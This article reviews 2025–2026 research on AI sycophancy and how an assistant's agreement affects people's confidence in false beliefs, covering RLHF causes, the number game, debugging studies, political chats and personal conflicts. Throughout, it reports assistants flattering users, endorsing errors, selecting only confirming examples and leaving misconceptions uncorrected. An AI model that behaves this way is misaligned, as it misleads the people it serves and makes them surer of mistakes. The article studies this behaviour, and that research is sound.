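# How an AI assistant's agreement affects confidence in false beliefs

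## What the experiments measure

Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science have only recently begun to study how an AI assistant's agreement affects a person's confidence, and the main experiments date from 2025 and 2026. In the kind of exchange they study, someone who is 60% sure that searing a steak seals in the juices asks a chatbot whether that is right. Searing browns the surface but keeps no juice in, yet the chatbot agrees and adds that a hot pan locks the moisture inside. The person is now 85% sure.

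In these experiments, the chatbot endorses the user's answer or opinion. It can do this by saying the user is right or by offering only examples that fit the user's guess. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used the second method in a game where people guess the rule behind sets of numbers.

Sycophancy is an assistant's general tendency, not a property of a single reply, to agree with or flatter users whether or not they are right. Agreeing with a user who is right is therefore not enough to show sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measures only agreement, using prompts in which the user signals a false belief. A reply scores 1 if it endorses that belief and 0 if it does not, and the assistant's sycophancy is the average score over those prompts and the replies it might give. *Sycophantic AI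 decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that also includes excessive flattery and validation.

Confidence is how likely a person says their own answer or view is to be correct (studies of opinions often say "certainty"). It can change even when the answer doesn't. The steak cook gave the same answer before and after the chat, so a survey that recorded only answers would have found no effect. A similar pattern appeared in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), in which 200 people discussed three policy questions with an AI. In about 63% of the discussions, the participant's opinion rating did not change, yet average confidence rose by 0.382 points on a five-point scale.

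Attitude extremity, a separate measure, is how far an opinion rating lies from the middle of the scale. Someone whose support for a plastics ban moves from 5 to 7 on a seven-point scale has become more extreme. People can also be very certain of a moderate view, so someone who stays at 5 can become surer of that rating without becoming more extreme.

### Why assistants tend to agree

Assistants agree with users partly because of how they are trained. Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and the developer adjusts the assistant towards replies that score well. If raters prefer agreement, the reward model learns to score it highly. In *Towards Understanding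 Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 such comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply the rater preferred. Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies.

For each question in a set where the user leaned towards a wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. In their idealised account, training multiplies each reply's original probability by *e* to the power *βr*, where *r* is the reply's score and *β* is the strength of the training. Mild training therefore makes agreement more common on the questions where agreement scores higher on average, and less common on the rest.

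In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a standard model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, and those clicks sometimes favour more agreeable replies. The company attributed the problem to a combination of changes, not to the clicks alone.

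*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already shifted towards an answer that someone had put forward in the prompt, so ratings are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Later training mostly added a readiness to drop a stated answer when the user objects.

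### The before-and-after design

Naveed and Fain's experiment is fairly typical of how researchers test the effect on people. Participants first rated how much they agreed with a statement, such as that a four-day week should become the standard, and how confident they were in that opinion. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of four assistants. All four ran on the same model and differed only in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before the conversation starts. One had no extra instructions, one was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were instructed to be agreeable, one mildly and the other strongly. After a chat of up to seven turns, participants rated their opinion and confidence again.

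Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in knowledge, stubbornness and everything else, so a later difference between them should come from the assistant. The first rating gives each person a baseline, which matters because some people call themselves "very confident" about nearly everything.

A rise from the first rating to the second is weak evidence that the assistant caused it, because people may grow surer simply from thinking about a question for five minutes or being asked it twice. The 0.382-point rise did not differ significantly between the four assistants (a difference is significant when chance alone would seldom produce one so large). Every group in the study chatted with an assistant, so the rise may have come from talking to an AI or just from thinking about four-day weeks.

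In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants each completed ten decision tasks from a set of thirty, beginning each one by indicating which way they were leaning. For each task, the researchers then assigned them to no chat, a chat with an assistant that imitated an ordinary consumer chatbot, or a chat with a more sycophantic one. Participants rated their certainty only after the final decision, so the chats' effect on certainty can only be estimated by comparison with the no-chat decisions.

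### What the agreeable assistant is compared with

So a great deal hangs on the other group. There are four common choices.

Participants in a no-chat control group answer the same questions without discussing them with an assistant. Comparing them with participants who do chat shows the total effect of consulting the AI, which is what someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot would want to know. However, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the assistant's agreement, because a chat also provides facts, arguments and extra time to think.

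A default assistant has no instruction to agree or disagree. Comparing it with a sycophantic one shows the effect of additional agreement, but a default assistant already agrees with users often. On three sets of two-option questions, where 50% would be even-handed, Naveed and Fain's default assistant sided with the user's stated view between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time. If users in both groups end up equally confident, agreement may have no effect, or both groups may have received enough of it to produce the full effect.

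Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without taking the user's side or opposing it. Both assistants had the same instructions on tone and format, so the conversations differed mainly in affirmation. This is the cleanest test of agreement itself, although the neutral assistant also gave users information, and those who had never met the other side's arguments may have lost confidence on reading them.

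Their three-week study also included a challenging assistant, which questions the user's view and offers counterarguments. A gap between the sycophantic and challenging groups is the hardest to interpret, because agreement may have raised confidence, challenge may have lowered it, or both. The result depended on the comparison group, since certainty in the sycophantic group was higher than in the challenging group but no different from the neutral group.

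### How large is an effect?

One study asks for confidence from 0 to 100 and another uses five labelled steps. To put results on a common footing, researchers divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. With the two groups' spreads pooled, the result is Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled SD

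Conlon and Schwardmann found certainty 0.14 SD higher after a chat with the ordinary assistant than after no chat, on tasks with a correct answer. If individual ratings had an SD of 20 points on a 100-point scale, that would be just under 3 points. Another way to picture it is that the average chat user would be surer than about 56% of the people who had no chat, where no effect at all would make it 50%. (This assumes bell-shaped scores.)

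Batista and Griffiths' game is at the other end of the range. Confidence rose by 9.5 points among players whose chatbot showed them only examples that fitted their guess (SD 20.5), and fell by 20.6 points among players who saw examples that contradicted it (SD 35.9). Dividing the 30.1-point difference by the pooled standard deviation of about 29 gives a *d* of 1.04. By the same calculation, the average player in the first group had a more positive change in confidence than roughly 85% of the second group. But *d* doesn't show how much each group changed, and about two thirds of the difference comes from the second group's loss of confidence.

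### Surer and right, or surer and wrong

People who learn something ought to become more confident, but a rise in confidence is harmful when accuracy does not rise with it. The match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. If a well-calibrated person is 70% confident in each of a hundred answers, about seventy of them will be right.

Take ten invented users who answer a factual question, chat with an assistant, and answer again.

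| | Users who are right | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 4 of 10 | 60% | 20 points |
| After a chat that only agrees | 4 of 10 | 80% | 40 points |
| After a chat that corrects mistakes | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0 points |

Users' confidence rises by 20 points in both chats, but their overconfidence doubles in one and disappears in the other. A researcher who recorded only confidence could not detect this difference.

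In the bottom row, two users are still wrong. If their confidence went up with everyone else's, they now hold their mistake more firmly than before, even though the group as a whole has improved. It therefore helps to look at right and wrong answers separately. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave machine-learning novices a quiz of true-or-false statements before and after they worked with a chatbot. They counted confidence as positive when the answer was right and negative when it was wrong, so growing surer of an error lowered the score. Their study had only 24 participants, so the scoring method is more useful than the exact figures.

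Conlon and Schwardmann could check accuracy on the tasks that had a correct answer. On those tasks, users' errors shrank by 0.12 SD while their certainty rose by 0.14 SD. The first figure is in units of error and the second in units of certainty, so their similar size does not show that calibration held steady.

### When is a belief false?

These measurements all require a known correct answer, which some tasks have. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, for example, participants estimated a taxpayer's bill from a simplified tax schedule and earned a bonus if they came within $500 of the correct figure.

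*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Most political opinions can't be checked as true or false, so a study like this can show people becoming more extreme or more certain, but it can show them becoming more wrong only if the opinion rests on a factual claim that someone can check.

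Judgements about one's own conduct fall somewhere in between. You can't look up whether a man was wrong to skip his sister's wedding, but other people's verdicts offer a rough standard. A common source is the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict they were in and readers vote on who was at fault. Naveed and Fain tested their assistants on posts whose writers the readers had judged to be in the wrong. This consensus is an imperfect substitute for truth, because the readers hear only one side of the story and Reddit's users aren't representative of people in general.

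Testing whether an assistant is consistent requires less agreement about who is right. Naveed and Fain also took 1,591 conflicts and presented each from both sides. The default assistant cleared both parties of blame in about 25% of them, and the strongly sycophantic one in about 63%. Sometimes nobody is at fault, but telling the assistant to please the user shouldn't change how often that is true. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) instead has people or AI models rate qualities such as obsequiousness in the assistant's replies. These ratings can establish that an assistant fawns, but not whether its user's belief is false.

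There are three competing explanations for the results. Batista and Griffiths argue that AI agreement makes people more confident in their errors, because they treat replies selected to fit their own guess as new evidence for it. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that assistants do lean towards the user's view, but that the information in their advice generally outweighs the flattery. A third possibility is that an AI's agreement makes people surer for the same reasons as a person's agreement, and to about the same degree.

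## The case that agreement makes people surer of wrong answers

Selected examples can mislead even someone who weighs evidence sensibly, so this view does not depend on users being vain or gullible. Batista and Griffiths showed mathematically how this can happen, then tested the idea with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960.

In Wason's puzzle, the experimenter tells players that the numbers 2-4-6 obey a hidden rule, and they try to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Most people suspect something like "even numbers going up by two" and propose sets that fit, such as 8-10-12. The experimenter confirms that 8-10-12 obeys the rule, and players take this as support for their guess. But the rule is simply "increasing numbers", so 8-10-12 would have passed whether the guess was right or wrong. Trying cases that fit a guess is often a good way to test it, but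 not when the guess is a narrower version of the true rule. Every case that fits the guess then also fits the rule, so no such test can show that the guess is wrong.

Wason's players chose their own tests, but a chatbot can choose the evidence for its user. If someone says that coffee seems to give them headaches, the chatbot might reply with three true cases of people who got headaches from coffee. The person still wouldn't know how many coffee drinkers never get them. This problem is different from hallucination, where a chatbot makes facts up.

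### How sensible reasoning goes wrong

After seeing the first piece of evidence, *d*₀ (here, 2-4-6), the user gives each possible rule *h* a probability, *p*(*h* | *d*₀). They then tell the chatbot one guess, *g*. Batista and Griffiths assume that users pick their guess in proportion to those probabilities, so a user who finds a rule 80% likely would guess it 80% of the time. The chatbot replies with a new example, *d*₁.

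An unbiased chatbot ignores the user's guess and draws its examples from the world. After each example, the user multiplies the probability of each rule by the chance of seeing that example if the rule were true, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Over many examples, the rule that best predicts them becomes the most probable. If the true rule is among those the user considered, its probability approaches 1.

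A sycophantic chatbot draws its example from the guess instead. The user doesn't know this and updates in the ordinary way, by Bayes' rule:

*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀) / Σ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*′) × *p*(*h*′ | *d*₀)

The sum on the bottom runs over every rule *h*′ and gives the overall chance, in the user's eyes, of seeing *d*₁.

Now average over many users who all started from the same evidence. To do that, we need to know how often each example turns up among them. A guess *g* comes up with probability *p*(*g* | *d*₀), and the chatbot then produces *d*₁ with probability *p*(*d*₁ | *g*), so the frequency of *d*₁ is

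Σ *p*(*d*₁ | *g*) × *p*(*g* | *d*₀)

This is the denominator of Bayes' rule with a different letter, so weighting each updated belief by the frequency of its example cancels the denominator. This leaves *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀), added up over all possible examples. The probabilities of all the examples under any one rule add up to 1, so the total is *p*(*h* | *d*₀). The average belief in each rule is therefore the same after the exchange as before.

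Suppose a game has 100 possible sets of even numbers, 20 of which go up by two, and the true rule is "any even numbers". After seeing 2-4-6, each of 100 users gives an 80% chance to "even numbers going up by two" and a 20% chance to "any even numbers". So 80 of them state the narrow rule, and the chatbot shows each of these users a set that fits it, such as 8-10-12. They assume the set was drawn at random from those that fit the true rule. On that assumption, it had a 1 in 20 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one, so it seems five times as likely if their rule is true as if the broad rule is (the likelihood ratio). Multiplying their original odds of 4 to 1 by five gives 20 to 1, so they are now 95% sure of a false rule. A second such example makes them 99% sure.

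The other 20 users state the broad rule, and the chatbot picks their examples from all 100 sets. About 16 of them see a set like 10-4-28, which rules out the narrow rule. The other 4 happen to see a set that goes up by two and become 95% sure of the narrow rule. Across all 100 users, 84 are now 95% sure of the narrow rule and 16 have ruled it out, so average belief in it is still 80%. An unbiased chatbot would have picked every user's example from all 100 sets. Eighty users would then have dropped the narrow rule, and average belief in it would have fallen to 19%.

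The factor of five is wrong, because a chatbot that matches its examples to the guess would have shown those 80 users a set like 8-10-12 whatever the game's rule was. The correct likelihood ratio is 1, so their belief should not have changed.

Average belief stays the same only because users state each rule in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If all 100 had stated the likelier rule, average belief in it would have risen to 95%, away from the truth. The individual rise in confidence also depends on users treating the examples as random draws. Someone who takes 8-10-12 as an illustration, equally likely under both rules, would stay at 80%. The mathematics therefore shows that a sensible person can become surer of an error in this way, but only an experiment can show whether this happens in practice.

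### The number game

Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play the game online with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. Players were given a set of numbers in each of three rounds, rather than proposing their own sets as Wason's players had. After seeing each set, they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100. The first set was always 2-4-6, and the chatbot supplied the other two.

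The researchers assigned players at random to one of five versions of the chatbot. One picked sets that fitted the player's guess, another picked sets that contradicted it, and a third went through a fixed list of random even numbers. All of these sets followed the true rule. The default and "agreeable" assistants had no instructions on how to pick sets, but the agreeable one was also instructed to validate the player's thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent and correct.

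An invented player sees 2-4-6, guesses "numbers going up by two" and rates their confidence in it at 65. If the chatbot picks sets that fit the guess, the second round brings 8-10-12, and the player repeats the guess and raises the rating to 71. The third round brings 20-22-24, and the rating rises to 75, a change of +10. Everything on the screen was true, but the player is now surer of a wrong guess. It allows odd sets such as 3-5-7, which the game's rule forbids. If the chatbot had picked sets that broke the guess, the second round might have brought 2-8-14. The player would have had to give up "going up by two", perhaps for "even numbers going up by equal steps", and would probably have rated the new guess lower.

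These are the actual results for four of the groups:

| How the chatbot picked its sets | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence, round 1 to round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default assistant | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Batista and Griffiths also report that the confidence of players who never found the rule rose by 10.5 points if the chatbot had fitted its sets to their guesses and fell by 15.8 points if its sets had broken their guesses.

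The default assistant's result is the most worrying for everyday use, since nobody had told it to agree. Its players found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random sets, a gap far too large to be chance. Their confidence also rose significantly. Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default assistant behaved much like one told to confirm. A statistical test of equivalence supported them, but it treated changes in confidence as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.3 points. Confidence in the confirming group rose only 9.5 points, so an assistant with no effect on confidence could have fallen within that limit.

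The table hides how sure the players were to begin with. Confidence can't go below zero, so a group whose average fell by 56.8 points must have started at 56.8 or more. Every group saw the same 2-4-6 first and chance decided who went where, so the default assistant's players should have started at about the same level. They would then have finished at 62 or higher, with about 6% of them right. Most of that overconfidence was there after the first round, before the chatbot had picked a single example. The default assistant added about five points to it and, more importantly, did nothing to take it away. (How much of the difference between the groups comes from people losing confidence when their guess fails is a separate dispute.)

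### How far the number game reaches

The players' confidence could have changed for other reasons, and the experiment has some weaknesses. In the random group, 16.1% of players left before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Those who gave up on the random sets may well have been the most confused. But these dropouts can't explain the main result. If the confidence of every missing player in the random group had stayed the same, the group's average would still have fallen by about 48 points. If none of them had found the rule, roughly 25% of the group would still have found it, about four times the rate with the default assistant.

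Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether each final guess was correct. The researchers had planned to use a different model but switched because this one was cheaper. It counted a guess as correct only if evenness was the sole requirement, so it marked half-right answers such as "even numbers going up by two" as wrong. Strict marking lowers the discovery rate in every group. It would create a difference between groups only if it marked some more harshly than others, which could happen if certain kinds of half-right answer cluster in one group. The players rated their own confidence, so marking errors could not have changed the overall rises and falls in the table.

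It is harder to tell whether the game's results apply to endorsement in words, because the confirming group and the mathematical argument both concern selected examples. An assistant that tells the steak cook that searing does seal in the juices may give no examples. The same logic ought to apply, since a "yes" that the assistant would have given whether or not the belief was true has a likelihood ratio of 1. But the confirming group's results don't show whether people treat a bare "yes" as they treat 8-10-12.

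The agreeable assistant comes closest to such a test. Of its players, 11.8% found the rule, more than with the default assistant and nearly as many as with the one that tried to disprove their guesses. Each group had roughly a hundred people, so this is about twelve players against six with the default assistant, and the difference may be chance. None of the planned comparisons between pairs of groups included the agreeable assistant. Still, this group should have done worst if warm praise were what kept people from finding the rule, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than the praise.

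The game is also abstract, and players have no prior attachment to a belief about 2-4-6. The median player spent 5.4 minutes on it for a payment of $1.10. Batista and Griffiths point out that the effect could be weaker or stronger for real beliefs, since people hold these more firmly, which leaves less room for a chatbot to move them, but assistants may be more likely to avoid giving offence on sensitive subjects.

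### Novices who kept their misconceptions

Bo and colleagues studied the question using debugging, a task that people do take to chatbots. Their 24 participants were undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each was asked to fix two programs, one that predicted who earns a high income and one that predicted which wines are good. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each program, such as lopsided data or a model so flexible that it memorised its training examples (overfitting). Participants wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes with a chatbot. Everyone used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, in varying order.

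Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A second model, which had notes on the planted mistakes, read each question and listed the misconceptions the student seemed to have. Both chatbots received this list. The sycophantic one was also told to affirm the student's beliefs even when they were flawed, offer solutions in line with them and never correct anything. The other received no further instructions and tended to correct the misconceptions.

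Students' programs improved by an average of 49.29% with the correcting chatbot and 4.78% with the sycophantic one, on a scale where 0% is the faulty program and 100% is the researchers' repaired version. The 4.78% gain was not significantly different from zero.

One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a problem that the wine program did not have. The chatbot agreed and supplied code, which the student took as a sign that they were on the right track. The student then spent several exchanges trying to make the irrelevant code run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot", the student said afterwards. The researchers classified 47.4% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot as this kind of unhelpful reliance, compared with 3% of those with the other chatbot.

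The confidence measure was the true-or-false quiz in which confident errors lower the score. It had twelve statements about each program, and scores could range from −100 to 100. Final scores were an estimated 21.6 points lower with the sycophantic chatbot than with the correcting one, though the gap was smaller among students who used chatbots often. The number of correct beliefs hardly differed between the two chatbots, but the correcting one changed how strongly students held their beliefs, mainly by weakening or overturning the wrong ones.

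Students' confidence in their wrong beliefs did not change significantly with the sycophantic chatbot. Bo and colleagues describe this as sycophancy reinforcing misconceptions, but it would be more exact to say that the chatbot left them uncorrected. Students also gave the two chatbots similar ratings for making them "more confident in my ideas". Leaving a mistake uncorrected can be just as bad for the student as reinforcing it, but these results support the claim that agreement *raises* confidence less strongly than the number game does.

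In this comparison, the correcting chatbot also had help that few real assistants have, from a second model that knew the answers and listed the user's misunderstandings. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the difference. They also pressed students to tell the chatbot their own theories, which gave it more misconceptions to agree with than open questions would have.

Students rarely noticed the sycophancy, which is perhaps the most useful finding for this view. When asked to compare the two chatbots, 12 of the 24 saw no difference and another 5 mentioned things like formatting or tone. Only 7 described anything resembling sycophancy. One student who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot blamed the quality of their own questions. Batista and Griffiths' argument requires users who don't know that the evidence they see depends on their guess. These students mostly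 fit that description, although fifteen minutes is a short time to get to know a chatbot.

### Errors that an ordinary assistant hands back

Both experiments relied heavily on chatbots with instructions to confirm. Ordinary assistants do sometimes endorse factual errors without being told to. In Naveed and Fain's tests, a default GPT-5.4-mini gave accurate answers to 59.6% of factual questions when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong one. (With the strongly sycophantic prompt, that fell to 8.7%.)

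*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examines a subtler form of agreement, in which a chatbot's advice repeats the user's own errors. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed the problem with an ordinary GPT-4o and then ranked the items again. Experts' rankings served as the correct answer. On average, people's first rankings had about two items at the top that did not belong there, and people who began with more such items received advice that contained more of them. The larger the share of a user's errors that the advice repeated, the worse the user's final ranking was.

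Koyuturk and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their study doesn't show whether users were surer of the errors the assistant repeated back to them. The assistant could also have recommended the same items if the user had never mentioned them, because some items are tempting to everyone and the model learned from human writing. A better test would give the assistant the same problem several times, each time with a different initial ranking chosen by the researcher.

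Teaching people about sycophancy did little to solve the problem. Halfway through, some participants watched a video about it, with tips such as leaving their own assumptions out of the question and asking for criticism. Afterwards, GPT-4o was less likely to put a user's wrong item in the same position the user had, but its answers still included just as many of the wrong items.

### Wrong answers that start with the AI

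In several larger experiments, people grew confident in errors that the AI itself supplied. These experiments show how much weight people give to a chatbot's false claims, but they do not test the effect of endorsing a user's existing error, because the users had not yet settled on the wrong answer or had chosen a different one.

In one experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), researchers asked 812 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They let some of them consult an AI model that nearly always got these questions wrong. Without the AI, people answered 28% of the questions correctly and their average confidence was 29.6. With it, they answered 10% correctly, their average confidence was 75.9, and they almost never said that they didn't know. When the researchers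 paid ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one, people with the AI did a little better, at 17% correct, but their confidence barely fell. The paper also describes experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people who consulted an erring AI became less accurate and more confident.

The gain of 46 points is much larger than any in the number game, probably in good part because of where people started. People who can't remember a uniform have almost no confidence in any answer, so a plausible one can raise it a long way, while someone who already believes an error has less room to rise. A good assistant would also be wrong less often than the film questions suggest, since Marcoccia and colleagues found that stronger models frequently answered all but the hardest one correctly.

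Wrong answers from an AI don't always make people surer. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos, and in the last round the researchers replaced the AI assistant, without telling them, with one that gave wrong answers. Accuracy dropped to around 20% among those who had not watched the relevant part of the video. Yet confidence was about the same with a helpful assistant, a deceptive one or none at all, so the wrong answers worsened people's calibration without raising their confidence. Any claim that AI errors regularly inflate confidence has to fit this result as well as the film questions.

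If people could tell from experience that an assistant was unreliable, these effects might fade with use. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Students first answered thirty questions alone, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser instructed to argue for an assigned answer. For some students, the adviser argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four discussions. It agreed with the student on two questions the student had confidently got wrong, and disagreed on two the student had got right. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the student. Most of the analysis concerns disagreements like this, so the experiments don't show how agreement alone affected confidence.

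When nobody told students the correct answers, 89% switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question after it had been wrong four times, and 90% did after it had been right four times. Students had felt unsure about that question, but the pattern held in a further experiment that used the correct answer each student was most confident about. Without feedback, 48% gave up their right answer for an adviser that had always been wrong and 38% for one that had always been right, a difference that could easily be chance. When students saw the correct answer after every discussion, 21% gave up their right answer for the adviser that had been wrong and 67% for the one that had been right. Feedback let students learn whether to trust the adviser, but few people who ask a chatbot about a medical symptom or a tax rule get it so promptly.

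Students in the first experiment did get feedback, but their confidence still rose well above their accuracy. Before the fifth discussion, they were 21% confident and 51% were right. Afterwards, they were 76% confident and 47% were right. Following the adviser made them much surer, but it could hardly have made them more accurate, because the adviser argued for the truth only half the time.

The students had some ability to tell good advice from bad. In the first discussion, when the adviser had no track record and the students felt confident about the question, it persuaded them 84% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and 57% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. Jones and colleagues found that correct advice had no such advantage on the questions where students had been least sure, perhaps because they knew too little about those subjects to spot a bad argument.

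## The same case for political opinions and personal conflicts

People also ask chatbots about abortion and family quarrels, where they can't look up who was right as they could with a physics question. Studies of real conversations cited by Ibrahim and colleagues found that AI systems are sycophantic most often when they give relationship advice. If agreement makes people more confident in mistaken beliefs, it could do so often in these conversations, but to study this, researchers first have to decide what would count as a mistake.

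### Chats about gun control

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues tested how an AI's agreement affects political views. In their first experiment, 1,083 Americans each had a short chat with one of four versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. One version was told to validate and affirm the participant's view of gun control, and another was told to question that view and open the participant up to other perspectives. The third was a default assistant, and the fourth talked about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the chat, participants rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were of their view.

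A second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, repeated this for abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The researchers took care to recruit fairly similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*).

The pets group controls for the effects of chatting with an AI and of answering the same questions twice. But unlike the pets group, the agreeing group had an assistant that both agreed with people and gave them material about guns.

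*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that attitude extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 with the agreeing assistant. If the scale runs from 0 to 100, someone who rated their support for gun control at 80 would move to about 83, and someone at 20 would move to about 17. These shifts are small, but they came from one brief conversation on subjects that most Americans have heard argued for years.

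The disagreeing assistant pushed people the other way. Extremity fell by 2.28 points compared with the pets group, and certainty fell as well.

Rathje and colleagues predicted that the default assistant would also make attitudes more extreme, but the rise with default GPT-4o was not significant. In the number game, however, the default assistant had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm. Perhaps GPT-4o was more even-handed about gun control than GPT-5.1 was about sets of numbers, since developers have good reason to be careful with politics. Or the default assistant may have had an effect too small to detect. Each group in the first experiment had about 270 people, and if strong agreement raises extremity by less than three points, mild agreement might raise it by one. Either way, the political results show the effect of an assistant instructed to agree, and they give little reason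 to expect the same from an ordinary one.

### Facts or validation

An agreeing assistant usually both praises the user's view and supplies facts that support it. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in a third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). One agreeing assistant gave supporting facts, and another only validated the user. They split the disagreeing assistant in the same way.

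The facts can be true. A supporter of gun control might hear that states with stricter laws tend to have fewer gun deaths, while an opponent might hear that many owners say they have used a gun to defend themselves. Each person would learn something true but hear only one side of the argument.

Among people who received facts, those with the agreeing assistant ended up with more extreme attitudes than those with the disagreeing one. Iyer reports no such difference among people who received no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the effects on both extremity and certainty, and that validation mainly made the chat more enjoyable.

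This fits the number game, where the choice of examples seemed to matter more than warm praise. The game left open whether a bare "yes" makes people surer. A bare "yes" seems to have very little effect on political opinions, but people may not think a chatbot has any special authority on abortion. They may well think it has some on cooking, so the steak cook could still take a bare "yes" seriously.

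Because this comparison is with a disagreeing assistant, the gap may come as much from unwelcome facts as from welcome ones. The experiment is better evidence that facts matter than that agreeable facts in particular cause the harm.

Participants also rated themselves against the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy, and the agreeing assistants inflated these ratings. This may be the clearest case of error in the political experiments, because a short chat about immigration can't make anyone more intelligent. Psychologists have found that people tend to rate themselves above average on desirable traits, so a further rise probably made the group's ratings less accurate. However, the finding may depend on what the agreeing assistant is compared with, since Ibrahim and colleagues saw no significant inflation over three weeks when they compared a sycophantic assistant with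 a neutral one.

### Who was wrong at Christmas?

Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts instead. They took four posts from "Am I the Asshole?" where the top comment blamed the poster but GPT-4o did not. In one, a man asked whether he was in the wrong after a Christmas at his brother's house. He had told his parents there that his wife was six weeks pregnant. When his siblings became suspicious, he told them too and asked them to keep it quiet. His brother told his own wife, who had had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, and she cried for the rest of the holiday.

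Each of 804 participants imagined having written one of these posts and read one reply. The sycophantic reply was GPT-4o's own, which reassured the man that sharing joyful news is natural and that he had been as cautious as he could. For the other reply, the researchers had GPT-4o argue, as a human commenter had, that he was to blame for announcing a pregnancy in the home of a woman who had just lost one, when he could have told his parents privately some other time. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the story and rated how much they had been in the right, from 1 to 7.

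People who read the sycophantic reply rated themselves 2.07 points higher on how right they felt. They were also less willing to apologise, make amends or change their own behaviour, with an average rating across those three items that was 1.34 points lower. Cheng and colleagues found an apology or an admission of fault in 50% of the messages from the sycophantic group and 75% of those from the other group. Half of the participants in each group read a version in the voice of a close friend, but this warmer style made no significant difference to how right they felt.

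Imagining a stranger's Christmas is different from having a quarrel of one's own, so the researchers ran a second experiment with real conflicts. They recruited people who had experienced something very similar to one of four situations, such as leaving a sibling off the guest list for a small party or going to an ex's art show without telling a partner. The 800 participants described what had happened and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. They could argue with the assistant, ask questions or press it for a verdict.

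The researchers ran both assistants on GPT-4o and instructed them to be polite and empathic. One treated the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and endorsed users about as often as ordinary commercial models did when given the same conversations. The other was told to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants with the agreeing assistant rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than those with the other assistant, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship.

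The differences and percentages that Cheng and colleagues report imply roughly these averages, on scales from 1 to 7:

| | After the critical assistant | After the agreeing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict: how far "I was in the right" | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Real conflict: how far "I was in the right" | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Imagined conflict: willingness to make repairs | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Real conflict: willingness to make repairs | 4.9 | 4.4 |

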